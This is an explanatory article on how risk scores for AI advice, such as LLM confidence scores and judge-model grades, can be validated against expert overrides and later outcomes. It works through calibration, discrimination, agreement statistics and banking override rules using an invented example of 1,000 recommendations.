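# Validating AI risk scores against expert overrides and real-world outcomes

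## What a risk score claims and how the claim is tested

A risk score is a number or grade that represents how likely a bad event is. Hospitals use risk scores to spot patients who may soon deteriorate, courts to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing, and lenders to estimate whether a borrower will default. Large language models now draft advice for doctors and loan officers, and developers have started to score the models' answers too, so that readers know how far to rely on each one.

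Validating a risk score means comparing it with a record of what turned out to be right. Institutions usually have two records they could use, one of when their experts overrode a recommendation and one of the outcomes that followed. Much of the disagreement about validation arises because earlier decisions shaped both records.

A widely used score can still fail the comparison. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system that many American hospitals had installed. When outside researchers checked it against patients' records, they found that it had missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it had raised alerts on 18% of all hospital patients.

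### Scores about people and scores about answers

Some scores describe a person or a case. ADNEX, the worked example in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Pretrial tools estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court. In both cases, the developer estimates how often the event occurs among people who share the available facts about the person being scored. The definition of the event, such as a tumour being malignant, does not involve an AI recommendation.

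Other scores rate an AI's own output. In *Know When You're Wrong*, for example, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) show a language model its answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and divide the probability the model assigns to "Yes" by the sum of the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No". If the model gives "Yes" 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75. This is a reliability score, the chance that the output is sound, so it is equivalent to a 25% risk that the output is faulty.

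Tempest-Walters (2025), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes leaving the grading to a second model, an LLM judge. In his hypothetical case, an AI recommends rejecting a mortgage application because of the applicant's short employment history. The judge checks the recommendation and its reason against the lender's policy and research on credit risk. It finds the conclusion consistent with policy but grades the evidence low, because employment history predicts default only weakly once income stability is taken into account. The low grade sends the case to an expert, who overrides the recommendation and adds that the applicant has recovered from a past bankruptcy. The AI then proposes conditional approval. Tempest-Walters presents the scheme as a concept and leaves testing it against real outcomes to future work. The scheme's "risk level" field grades how severe the harm would be, not how likely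 it is.

A grade such as "low" can rank answers by risk, but nobody can check whether it is too high or too low until someone assigns it a frequency. A percentage must also specify the event it refers to. For example, a 90% probability that an answer is correct does not give the probability of harm, because some wrong answers are harmless and some defensible answers lead to bad outcomes.

Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, use hypothetical figures for a patient with chest discomfort to show how much the patient's overall risk can differ from the risk of the most likely diagnosis. The AI gives reflux a probability of 52%, muscle pain 18%, acute coronary syndrome 18%, pulmonary embolism 8% and aortic dissection 4%. The chance of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days is 0.1% for reflux or muscle pain, 15% for acute coronary syndrome, 10% for pulmonary embolism and 50% for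 aortic dissection. Multiplying each probability by its risk and adding the results gives an overall risk of 5.57%. A doctor who reads only the top diagnosis would assume a risk of 0.1%, which is too low by a factor of more than fifty. Aortic dissection, the least likely cause on the list, accounts for 20 of the roughly 56 deaths or cardiac arrests expected among 1,000 such patients.

The sum is valid only if the diagnostic probabilities are right and the patient's details give no further information about the danger once the diagnosis is known. So "52%" may be a good estimate of the probability of a diagnosis and still be the wrong number to test against deaths.

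### From score to decision to outcome

A risk score has an effect only when someone acts on it, so Liu and colleagues describe each case by the facts known beforehand, the decision, and the outcome. The score is computed from the facts and logged. The log entry is useful to a tester only if it includes the time and the model version.

The judge then decides whether to release the defendant outright, release him under conditions, set bail or order detention, and the court file records the decision. If an AI made a recommendation, the important entry for validation is whether the expert accepted it or departed from it. Tempest-Walters would store this as a yes-or-no field, together with the expert's revised recommendation. A recorded departure doesn't show that the expert was right.

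The outcome is recorded last, sometimes months later, in a court register, a billing system or a patient's chart. Often the entry is a proxy outcome, a recorded event used in place of the harm of interest, such as a rearrest in place of a crime.

The record of a case shows only the outcome that followed the decision taken. A judge who detains a defendant, for example, never learns whether the defendant would have come to court if released. Liu and colleagues use the standard notation of causal inference, in which Y(1) is the outcome under one decision and Y(0) is the outcome under the other. The outcome under the decision not taken is called the counterfactual outcome.

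Formal validation studies have rules to keep these records from contaminating one another. *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (Chen, Lu and Simonetti, 2023), written by three statisticians at the US Food and Drug Administration, advises developers to lock the algorithm before anyone collects or unmasks the test data. It also says that whoever interprets the device's output should not know the true answer, and whoever establishes the true answer should not know the output. A hospital that already uses the score can lock the algorithm, but it can't easily follow the masking rule if it treats its doctors' overrides as the truth, because a doctor deciding whether to override has seen the score.

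### The terms of a test

The reference standard is the record that a tester treats as the truth. Chen and colleagues define it as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present. A pathologist can examine a tumour that surgeons have removed, but no comparable test can establish whether a rejected mortgage would have ended in default.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks the cases that fail above the cases that do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen case that failed has a higher score than a randomly chosen case that did not, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In a test of ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, the AUC was 0.91.

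Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 20% of the cases given a 20% risk should have the predicted outcome. ADNEX ranked patients very well but was less well calibrated, and on average it underestimated their risk. Van Calster and colleagues report 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied, which means those probabilities add up to about 353 cancers, while the women had 434.

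The AUC can't reveal this kind of error because it uses only the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues give the extreme example of dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. The AUC would not change, but a woman who almost certainly has cancer would be given a risk below 1% and advised against the surgery she needs.

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases in which the event occurs. Using a 10% risk threshold, ADNEX flagged 578 women as high risk, and 414 of them had cancer, a value of 72%. The value was this high partly because nearly half the women in the study had a malignant tumour. It would normally be lower at the same threshold where malignancy is rarer.

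None of these measures shows by itself that a score is worth using, and Van Calster and colleagues say that no AUC value shows a model is useful. The journal version of their paper, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists four things as essential to report: the AUC, a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted probabilities for cases with and without the event, and a measure of whether decisions based on the score do more good than harm.

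Predictive validity, a term from psychological testing, is how well a score, fixed beforehand, predicts the later event it is used to anticipate. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) gives the example of checking whether a depression questionnaire's scores predict later depressive episodes. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) adds that the predicted event must be related to the concept being measured but lie outside it. A judge model would not show predictive validity by predicting its own later grades.

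*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) distinguishes predictive validity, which it ties to performance in real deployment, from concurrent validity, which is agreement with another measure taken at about the same time. An expert who overrides a score usually does so soon after it is produced and looks at much the same facts, so agreement between the expert and the score is closer to evidence of concurrent validity. A test of predictive validity needs later outcomes, such as harm that appears a month after the score.

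### A thousand invented cases

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations and states a chance of failure for each. A recommendation fails if acting on it leads to harm. The example is invented, so we can specify every outcome, including what would have happened if someone had acted on the recommendations that experts rejected.

| Stated chance of failure | Cases | Would fail if followed | True failure rate | Experts override | Overrides that would have failed |
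|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (5%) | 600 | 30 | 5% | 30 | 5 |
| Medium (20%) | 300 | 45 | 15% | 90 | 30 |
| High (50%) | 100 | 30 | 30% | 70 | 26 |
| All | 1,000 | 105 | 10.5% | 190 | 61 |

Pairing each of the 105 failures with each of the 895 recommendations that would have been sound gives the 93,975 pairs used to compute the AUC.

- Each of the 30 failures in the high band outranks the 825 sound cases in the two lower bands, which gives 24,750 correctly ordered pairs.
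- Each of the 45 failures in the medium band outranks the 570 sound cases in the low band, which gives another 25,650.
- Failures in the low band outrank nothing.
- Pairs within the same band are ties. There are 2,100 in the high band, 11,475 in the medium band and 17,100 in the low band, 30,675 in all, and they count half.

The AUC is therefore (50,400 + 15,337.5) / 93,975, or 0.70. The score's ranking is clearly better than chance but far from perfect.

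The score's probabilities, however, are too high overall. If they were right, 5% of the 600 in the low band, 20% of the 300 in the medium band and 50% of the 100 in the high band would fail, for a total of 30 + 60 + 50 = 140. The actual total is 105. The low band's probability is exactly right, so all of the excess comes from the medium and high bands. In the high band, 30% fail rather than the predicted 50%, and this 30% is also the positive predictive value of the high flag.

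Once the true rates are known, the score can be calibrated by replacing 20% with 15% and 50% with 30%. Its AUC stays at 0.70 because the cases keep the same ranking. Conversely, Humpherys and Jones note that a model which gives everyone the average rate is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. Here, that model would assign 10.5% to all 1,000 recommendations and have an AUC of 0.5.

Real language models can also rank their answers reasonably well while being poorly calibrated. Xie and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on seven benchmarks and found an average AUC of 0.806 for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 16 percentage points on average. Further training on correct answers cut this gap to about 3 points and raised the AUC to 0.879, so ranking and calibration can improve together, though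 neither guarantees the other.

*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, found a wider gap between ranking and calibration in GPT-4.1-Mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. The model ranked its answers about as well as its competitors did, but its calibration error exceeded 39 points out of 100 under every method tried. The study recommends prioritizing good ranking when deciding which answers to withhold, and good calibration for any number a clinician will read.

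With an AUC of 0.70, reducing failures also means rejecting many sound recommendations. If the institution in the example followed only the recommendations in the low band, the failure rate among those it followed would fall from 10.5% to 5%, but it would reject 325 sound recommendations, 36% of all the sound ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff for factual questions. In its simulation, with an AUC of 0.71, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the valid answers. According to the paper, most published AUCs for such questions are between 0.70 and 0.85.

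### What an institution can see

No hospital or bank would ever have the full table. It would know the stated probabilities, that its experts overrode 190 recommendations, and eventually that 44 of the 810 accepted recommendations failed. For the 190 overrides, it might learn how the expert's alternative turned out, but not what would have happened if the expert had followed the AI's recommendation. It therefore could not know that 61 overrides prevented a failure and the other 129 rejected sound advice, that there were 105 true failures in total, or that the AUC was 0.70.

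Counting every override as a failure would give 190 failures, while counting only the recorded failures of accepted recommendations would give 44. The institution would have to act on all 1,000 recommendations to find the true number, including the ones its experts thought dangerous.

Some researchers treat an expert's override as the best available sign that a recommendation was bad. Others hold that only later outcomes can show whether a stated risk was right. Statisticians who accept neither overrides nor outcomes as they stand try to correct both for the past decisions that shaped them. Still others would instead test whether people make better decisions with the score than without it.

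## The view that expert judgement is the standard

Overrides start to accumulate on the day an institution begins using an AI system, while outcomes may take months or years. By then the supplier may have replaced the model, so the outcomes describe a system no longer in use. *AI Epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) notes that the British Doctors Study, which helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer, followed 34,439 doctors over five decades, whereas an institution that pays for AI monitoring wants some benefit within months.

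Serious harm can also be too rare to test a score against. If one recommendation in 2,000 leads to a serious injury, a hospital that acts on 10,000 recommendations a year will see about five injuries, which is too few to tell a good score from a mediocre one. The same hospital might collect a thousand overrides in that year.

Outcome records don't include failures that experts prevented. In the example of 1,000 invented cases, experts stopped 61 of the 105 recommendations that would have led to harm. Those 61 appear only among the overrides, mixed in with 129 rejections of sound advice.

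Experts may also have information that the system lacks. In a small study by Tempest-Walters, the language model GPT-5 recommended laser treatment for a 54-year-old woman with narrow drainage angles in her eyes. An automated grader rated the advice's agreement with published clinical guidelines as high. The ophthalmologist who reviewed the case overrode the advice and asked for further evaluation first. Tempest-Walters attributes the disagreement to a protocol at the ophthalmologist's institution.

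Finally, later events can't settle some of the questions that institutions ask about AI advice. How a recommendation turns out doesn't establish whether it was reckless or followed professional rules. Tempest-Walters accepts that such outcomes can't validate his grade for conformity with guidelines. He proposes to check it against regulatory violations, breaches of professional standards and complaints, but most of these are also records of somebody's judgement.

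### What banking supervisors do with overrides

Lenders have used credit scores that their staff can overrule for decades, and regulators have written rules for the practice. The Open Risk Manual, an online reference work, defines a "high-side override" as a person rejecting an application that the scoring system would accept. Staff can also accept an application that the system would reject. Only this second kind of override produces a loan, so lenders can't observe whether applicants rejected in a high-side override would have repaid.

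The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) requires banks to document, justify and approve each override. The teams that develop and validate a model must then find out why staff overrode it and whether a weakness in the model was the cause. They report overrides to senior management and the board. The same rules forbid banks to ignore an approved model's output, even when they dislike it for commercial reasons. So a high override rate may mean that the model is bad, or that loan officers want to make more loans than a good model would allow.

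Bahrain's central bank (CBB) requires banks to identify overrides and track their performance separately, which tests the banks' experts as well as their models.

In the United States, the main reference for fifteen years was the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. Its covering letter lists three core elements of validation: assessing whether the model's design is sound, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. Under the letter, a bank that lacks the data for one of these checks should give even more attention to the model's limitations and inform senior management of them.

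The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. It doesn't mention overrides. For models whose design relies heavily on expert judgement, it recommends using outcomes to evaluate the quality of that judgement, which is the reverse of treating the expert as the standard.

The new guidance is not enforceable, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. A bank that wants to score a language model's lending advice must therefore rely on its own risk management. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. It also said a request for information on how banks use AI would follow. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported that the OCC had given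 its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of what it calls "super intelligence", without setting new expectations for banks.

None of these rules treats an override as proof that a model was wrong. The Gulf rules use overrides as a reason to investigate, not as a reference standard.

### How to build an expert standard

An ordinary override is a weak form of expert judgement because one person makes it during a working day, often with the score on the screen. Researchers who want a stronger standard usually convene a panel, in the following steps.

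1. They draw a sample of cases that includes some the score rated as safe, because otherwise the panel could never find a failure that the score had missed.
2. Each expert receives the facts of the case and the AI's recommendation, but sees neither the score nor the other experts' grades.
3. The experts grade the recommendation independently on a written scale.
4. Where their grades differ, they discuss the case or a senior colleague decides it. This step is called adjudication.
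5. The researchers keep the original grades, because grades that the experts have already reconciled can't show how far they agreed to begin with.

The percentage of cases on which experts agree is a poor measure of their agreement, because two experts who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

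Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each expert kept the same overall mix of grades but assigned them at random. Suppose two experts review 100 recommendations and each accepts 50. They both accept 45, both reject 45 and disagree about 10. Observed agreement is 0.90, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

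For ordered grades such as low, medium and high, a weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance. With squared weights, which are common, a gap of two grades counts four times as much as a gap of one.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) serves a similar purpose for numerical grades. It is the share of the total variance in grades that comes from real differences between cases. If the variance between cases is 8 and the variance among graders looking at the same case is 2, the ICC is 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.80.

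Kappa can fall sharply when nearly all the cases are in one class. Suppose the two experts review another 100 recommendations, and each accepts 95 and rejects 5, but they never reject the same one. They still agree on 90 of the 100. But chance agreement is now 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa falls from 0.80 to −0.05.

That kappa reflects a real gap in the evidence, not just a quirk of the formula. The experts never agreed that a recommendation was bad, so their grades give no evidence that they can recognize a bad one. But a handful of cases could change the figure substantially. If the experts had shared four of their five rejections, kappa would have been 0.79, and if they had shared three, 0.58. The ICC has the same weakness, since it also requires cases that differ from one another.

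AI advice that is usually sound will often produce this kind of sample. Researchers can add more doubtful cases to the panel's sample, although the resulting kappa then applies to that mix of cases. It also helps to publish the full table of grades and to report agreement on acceptances and rejections separately. For the second sample, this would show that the experts never agreed on a rejection.

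### Trusting experts where they agree

Expert panels are expensive, and most institutions' logs contain only one expert's decision per case. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a way to find agreement among experts in such logs.

De-Arteaga and colleagues first train a model to predict the experts' decisions from the recorded facts. If the model can predict with near certainty that an expert will reject a certain kind of case, the experts seem to treat such cases alike. But the certainty might come from a single expert who handled most of them. To check whether the prediction draws on the decisions of many experts, they use influence functions, which estimate how much a prediction would change if particular past cases had counted for less.

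Where the experts pass both checks, the method treats their decision as the correct answer, or label. Elsewhere, it uses the recorded outcome. A loan officer's rejection would therefore not count as a failure by itself unless nearly every officer would have made the same decision.

The method fails when the experts share a bias. Suppose the 1,000 recommendations concern loans and every expert distrusts applicants with short employment histories. Suppose also that 40 of the 129 sound recommendations they rejected were for such applicants. Because the experts were perfectly consistent, the method would label all 40 as failures. A score that wrongly marked down short employment histories would then do well in the test.

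More data from the same experts would not reveal the mistake, because shared knowledge and shared prejudice look the same in the log. A few loans to such applicants could reveal it, but no such loans exist if every expert rejects the applicants. The method therefore relies most heavily on the experts where nobody can check them. This is a realistic danger in lending. Tempest-Walters cites research on bankers to support his warning that loan officers may set stricter terms for some groups whose risk of default is no higher.

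### AI Epidemiology and the composite label

Tempest-Walters has made the most complete attempt to base a scoring system for AI advice on expert overrides. His approach comes from epidemiology. Epidemiologists linked smoking to lung cancer before anyone knew the molecular mechanism, and he argues that an institution could similarly learn which kinds of AI output tend to fail without understanding how the model produced them.

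In his design, software records the question put to the AI, its conclusion and its reasons. The software then assigns three grades, each high, medium or low: a "risk level" for how much is at stake in the case, an "alignment score" for how well the advice fits the institution's guidelines, and an "accuracy score" for whether the AI's facts and reasoning are correct. It produces these grades by comparing the advice with relevant passages retrieved from professional documents.

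The software also tracks what the expert does next. If the AI recommends one drug and the doctor prescribes another, the software records an override and the doctor's alternative, without asking the doctor to fill in a form. This saves time, but the record doesn't include the doctor's reason. The doctor may have found an error, or the patient may have refused the first drug.

A "reliability score" then estimates how likely the advice is to fail. It starts as the lower of the alignment and accuracy grades, and the system revises it as evidence accumulates. Under his definition, an output fails if an expert overrides it, or if an expert accepts it and an adverse outcome follows. Failure is therefore a composite label covering two quite different events.

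Tempest-Walters proposes validating the grades against overrides first and outcomes later, and he describes outcomes as the more reliable evidence. In his invented example, the AI recommends rejecting a mortgage applicant who has a credit score of 550 and a perfect payment record since a medical bankruptcy 28 months ago. Advisers in the example override 68% of similar rejections, and the resulting loans default at a rate of 2.8%, compared with 3.6% for all the bank's mortgages. The system lowers the reliability score because the overrides suggest that the AI's advice is unreliable and the outcomes support the advisers.

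The example works because the advisers' overrides created loans. If the AI had recommended approval and the advisers had refused, there would have been no repayments to check their judgement against. Tempest-Walters recognizes that a system trained on overrides could entrench experts' errors. His main safeguard is to let outcomes prevail once enough of them contradict the experts, though he leaves the threshold to later studies. That safeguard cannot work where experts reject every case of a certain kind, because those cases produce no outcomes that could contradict them.

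The design also uses overrides both to help revise the grades and as one of the events the grades are supposed to predict. A fair test would need overrides that played no part in the revisions.

The composite label has an advantage over either record alone. In the example of 1,000 cases, it captures all 105 true failures (the 61 that experts prevented and the 44 that followed accepted recommendations). But it also counts as failures the 129 sound recommendations that experts rejected, which make up more than half of its total of 234.

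| Stated chance of failure | True failure rate | Override rate | Failure rate under the composite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (5%) | 5% | 5% | 9% |
| Medium (20%) | 15% | 30% | 35% |
| High (50%) | 30% | 70% | 74% |
| All cases | 10.5% | 19% | 23.4% |
| AUC of the score | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Both expert-based records make the score's ranking look better than it is. The AUC against overrides compares each of the 190 overridden recommendations with each of the 810 accepted ones, which makes 153,900 pairs. The score ranks the overridden recommendation higher in 105,900 pairs and ties in 38,100. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (105,900 + 19,050) / 153,900, or 0.81. The same calculation with the composite label gives 0.77.

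The true AUC is only 0.70. The difference arises because the experts are more likely to reject a sound recommendation when its score is higher. They reject 4% of sound recommendations in the low band, 24% in the medium band and 63% in the high band. A test against overrides counts each wrongly rejected high-scoring recommendation as a correct prediction. This would happen whether the score influenced the experts or they independently made the same errors as the score.

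The test misjudges calibration even more, because it reverses the direction of the error. The score's probabilities imply 140 failures, but only 105 recommendations would truly have failed, so the probabilities are too high. The institution would conclude that they were too low, because it recorded 190 overrides. If it corrected the score to match the overrides, it would raise the medium band from 20% to 30% and the high band from 50% to 70%, making both at least twice the true rates.

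### The evidence for AI Epidemiology

Tempest-Walters reports a feasibility study with three cases and one expert. GPT-5 gave a diagnosis and treatment plan for a man with a scratched cornea, a woman with narrow drainage angles, and a child with a nerve palsy affecting one eye. The study used NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions from documents its user supplies, in place of the grading software. A consultant ophthalmologist reviewed NotebookLM's work in October 2025.

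In all three cases, the ophthalmologist accepted the tool's summaries of the question, conclusion and reasons, and agreed with its risk level and accuracy score. He agreed with its alignment score in two cases. Tempest-Walters reports ICCs of 1.0 for risk level, 1.0 for accuracy, 0.67 for alignment and 0.89 overall. These figures are identical to the proportions of ratings on which the ophthalmologist and the tool agreed, which was eight out of nine overall.

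Only the risk levels, which were low, medium and high, support the reported ICC of 1.0, and there were only three cases. The tool graded accuracy as high in every case and the ophthalmologist agreed each time. Because those grades did not vary, their ICC is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The tool also graded alignment as high in every case, but the ophthalmologist disagreed once. For those grades, the usual formulas give an ICC of 0, and kappa is also 0.

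The ophthalmologist was also reviewing grades that the tool had already assigned, which makes agreement more likely than if he had graded the answers independently. The most telling result is the study's one override, which concerned the treatment plan for the woman with narrow drainage angles. The plan had received high grades for alignment and accuracy. Under the scheme's own rule, those grades produce a high reliability score, so the only answer the expert rejected would have been presented as reliable.

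Tempest-Walters acknowledges that three cases and one expert can't show whether the results generalize. He planned a second phase with more than 500 cases and a record of outcomes. His paper also includes a chess demonstration in which GPT-2, a much older language model, generates advice to move a pawn that White does not have. A chess engine could confirm that the human correction was right, but the example's history of 165 similar cases with 85% consensus was simulated.

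The design is inconsistent about what experts see. It hides the grades from them to keep the scores from changing their decisions. But it also displays a warning beside any advice with low reliability, and the sample warning includes both the grades and the rate at which experts overrode similar advice, 71%. A doctor who reads this and rejects the advice raises the percentage that the next doctor will see. Tempest-Walters intends such figures as a description that experts can contest, not as a suggestion, but they may still sway doctors.

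An override made in this way is no longer an independent check on the score, because the warning may have led the expert to reject the advice. An institution can still use it to decide where to look for problems, much as under the Gulf banking rules. Studies of actual decisions are needed to determine separately whether experts' overrides are usually right.

The system also attaches a warning to advice with medium or low reliability, but normally not to advice with high reliability, although it may still do so when the stakes are high. Suppose that, in the example of 1,000 cases, experts came to rely on these warnings and stopped checking cases in the low-risk band. The 30 overrides in that band would disappear and the other 160 would remain. The score's AUC against overrides would rise from 0.81 to 0.90, although neither the score nor the advice had changed. The five failures that experts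 used to catch in that band, all of which the score had missed, would then occur.

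## The view that outcomes are the standard

An institution that recorded outcomes would notice those five extra failures. While experts were still checking the low-risk band, they accepted 570 of its recommendations, and 25 of those failed. Once they stopped checking, 30 of 600 would fail.

The case for testing against outcomes starts with what a probability means. If an AI system gives 300 recommendations a 20% chance of failure each, about 60 should fail if the estimate is right, and expert opinion can't change how many do. A single failure or success doesn't show that the 20% was wrong, so the test requires counting failures across many cases.

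Experts can share blind spots as well as prejudices. In the example of 1,000 cases, the experts accepted 44 recommendations that later failed, and all 44 would count as sound in a test against overrides alone.

Weather forecasters developed this kind of test early, because they can soon compare a forecast with the weather. In 1950 Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed grading probability forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. Four years later the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, in which he reviewed about twenty studies comparing clinicians with simple formulas on questions such as whether a parolee would reoffend or a trainee would pass a course. In all but one, the formula did at least as well. Meehl could compare the two only because he could check both against later events.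 If he had used the clinicians' judgement as the reference standard, no formula could have outperformed them.

### From a count to a curve

The simplest check of calibration compares totals. The observed-to-expected ratio (O:E) is the number of failures divided by the sum of the stated probabilities. In the example of 1,000 cases, it is 105 / 140, or 0.75. A ratio below 1 means the probabilities are too high on average, and a ratio above 1 means they are too low.

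The calibration intercept measures the same kind of error on a different scale. Statisticians convert each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), and take the natural logarithm. They then find the constant that, when added to every case's log odds, makes the predicted total equal the observed total. Here the constant is −0.38, and adding it multiplies all the odds by 0.68. The predicted risks in the three bands would change from 5%, 20% and 50% to 3.5%, 14.6% and 40.5%. This would correct the total, but the prediction for the low band, which was accurate before, would be too low, and the prediction for the high band would still be well above its true rate of 30%.

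A single constant fails because the stated probabilities are also too far apart. The calibration slope detects this. The tester fits a logistic regression that predicts failure from the stated log odds, and the slope is the coefficient on those log odds. A slope of 1 means that the spread is right. A slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme, and above 1 that they are too cautious. In the example the slope is 0.72, and the fitted equation is:

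corrected log odds = −0.79 + 0.72 × stated log odds

Applying this equation to the score is called logistic recalibration, or Platt scaling in machine learning. It changes the bands to about 5%, 14% and 31%, close to the true rates of 5%, 15% and 30%.

Van Calster and colleagues report a calibration intercept of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93 for ADNEX, the ovarian cancer model, so its probabilities had roughly the right spread but were too low.

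A score can pass all these checks and still be wrong in the middle of its range. To find such errors, testers draw a calibration plot, with stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated score follows the diagonal. Testers can sort the cases by stated risk, divide them into five or ten equal groups and plot one point for each. Or they can draw a smoothed curve, which estimates the failure rate at each stated probability from cases with similar stated probabilities. Smoothing avoids grouping patients with quite different risks. The curve for ADNEX lay almost entirely above the diagonal, so the model underestimated risk at nearly every level.

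Even a perfect calibration curve can miss some errors. Suppose a score gives 20% to a group in which half the patients have a 10% risk and the other half 30%. That matches the group's average risk but is wrong for every patient. Van Calster and colleagues call a score moderately calibrated if its predictions match observed rates at each stated probability, and strongly calibrated if they match for every combination of patient characteristics. They consider strong calibration unachievable in practice, but separate plots for subgroups can reveal some of these errors.

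### One number for calibration error

Many machine-learning papers reduce the plot to a single figure, the expected calibration error (ECE). For each group, or bin, the tester takes the gap between the average stated probability and the observed rate, ignoring its sign, and multiplies it by the group's share of all cases. For the 1,000 recommendations:

- The low band has no gap and contributes nothing.
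- The medium band has a gap of 0.05 and 30% of the cases, so it contributes 0.015.
- The high band has a gap of 0.20 and 10% of the cases, so it contributes 0.020.

The ECE is 0.035, an average error of 3.5 percentage points.

The ECE can depend heavily on the choice of bins. Suppose a score assigns a 10% risk to 100 cases and a 30% risk to another 100, and 20% of each group fails. The ECE is 0.10 with a separate bin for each group, but zero with a single bin because the errors cancel.

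Using many small bins creates the opposite problem. Among ten cases that each have a true risk of 10%, the observed rate will often be 0% or 20% by chance. It will differ from 10% by about 7 percentage points on average, and the ECE counts that difference as miscalibration. With 100 such cases, the average difference falls to 2.4 points.

Chance gaps between predicted and observed risk probably explain why ADNEX's ECE after recalibration, 0.017, fell below its own 95% confidence interval of 0.019 to 0.050. Van Calster and colleagues calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the same patients. Resampling adds random gaps, which raise the ECE instead of cancelling out because the ECE ignores their sign.

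The integrated calibration index averages the distance between the smoothed curve and the diagonal, so it depends on the smoothing method rather than on bins. Neither figure shows whether a score is too high or too low, which a doctor or lender needs to know before correcting it.

### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a failure counts as 1 and a non-failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Brier's original version added the squared errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles the score.

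In the low band, each of the 30 failures contributes 0.95², or 0.9025, and each of the 570 sound recommendations contributes 0.05², or 0.0025. Together they contribute 28.5. The medium band contributes 39 and the high band 25. Dividing the total of 92.5 by 1,000 gives a Brier score of 0.0925.

In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed how to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

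Uncertainty depends only on the overall failure rate. It equals that rate times the rate of non-failure, here 0.105 × 0.895 = 0.0940, which is also the Brier score of a model that predicts the overall failure rate for every case.

Resolution measures how far the bands' failure rates differ from the overall rate of 10.5%. For each band, the tester squares the difference between the two rates and multiplies the result by the band's share of cases. Miscalibration uses the squared difference between each band's stated probability and its actual failure rate, weighted the same way.

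| Band | Share of cases | Stated risk | Actual rate | Resolution | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 5% | 5% | 0.0018 | 0 |
| Medium | 30% | 20% | 15% | 0.0006 | 0.0008 |
| High | 10% | 50% | 30% | 0.0038 | 0.0040 |
| All | 100% | 14% | 10.5% | 0.0062 | 0.0048 |

Computed from unrounded values, 0.0940 − 0.0062 + 0.0048 comes to 0.0925. The three parts add up exactly because every case in a band has the same stated probability. If a tester grouped cases with different probabilities, the formula would need extra terms.

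The high band contains only a tenth of the cases but causes most of the miscalibration, because squaring penalizes one large error more than several small ones. Restating the bands at their true rates removes the miscalibration and lowers the Brier score to 0.0878, but leaves resolution and the AUC unchanged. To improve either, the developer would need better information about which recommendations fail.

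A low Brier score can reflect little improvement over giving everyone the average risk. For example, a model's score of 0.0925 is only slightly better than the 0.0940 that the average risk would score. The scaled Brier score measures this improvement as 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the average-risk score, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction. In this example, the scaled score is 0.016 before recalibration and 0.066 afterwards. For ADNEX, it was 0.47 before and 0.53 afterwards.

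### Choosing among 32 measures

Van Calster and colleagues judge 32 measures by two criteria. A measure should be proper, meaning that no wrong set of probabilities can be expected to score better than the true ones. It should also either describe statistical performance alone or correctly account for the consequences of different errors. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* reports that 17 measures met both criteria, 14 met one, and the F1 score, a common measure in machine learning, met neither.

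Van Calster and colleagues' recalibration of ADNEX shows why properness matters. It improved the Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118, but at the usual threshold of 10%, the share of patients classified correctly fell from 79% to 69%, and the F1 score fell too. Recalibration had raised the probabilities, so more women with benign tumours crossed the threshold. A hospital that chose the version with the higher accuracy would therefore have kept the worse probabilities. Accuracy counts an unnecessary operation as heavily as a missed cancer, whereas a doctor who acts at 10% treats the missed cancer as nine times worse.

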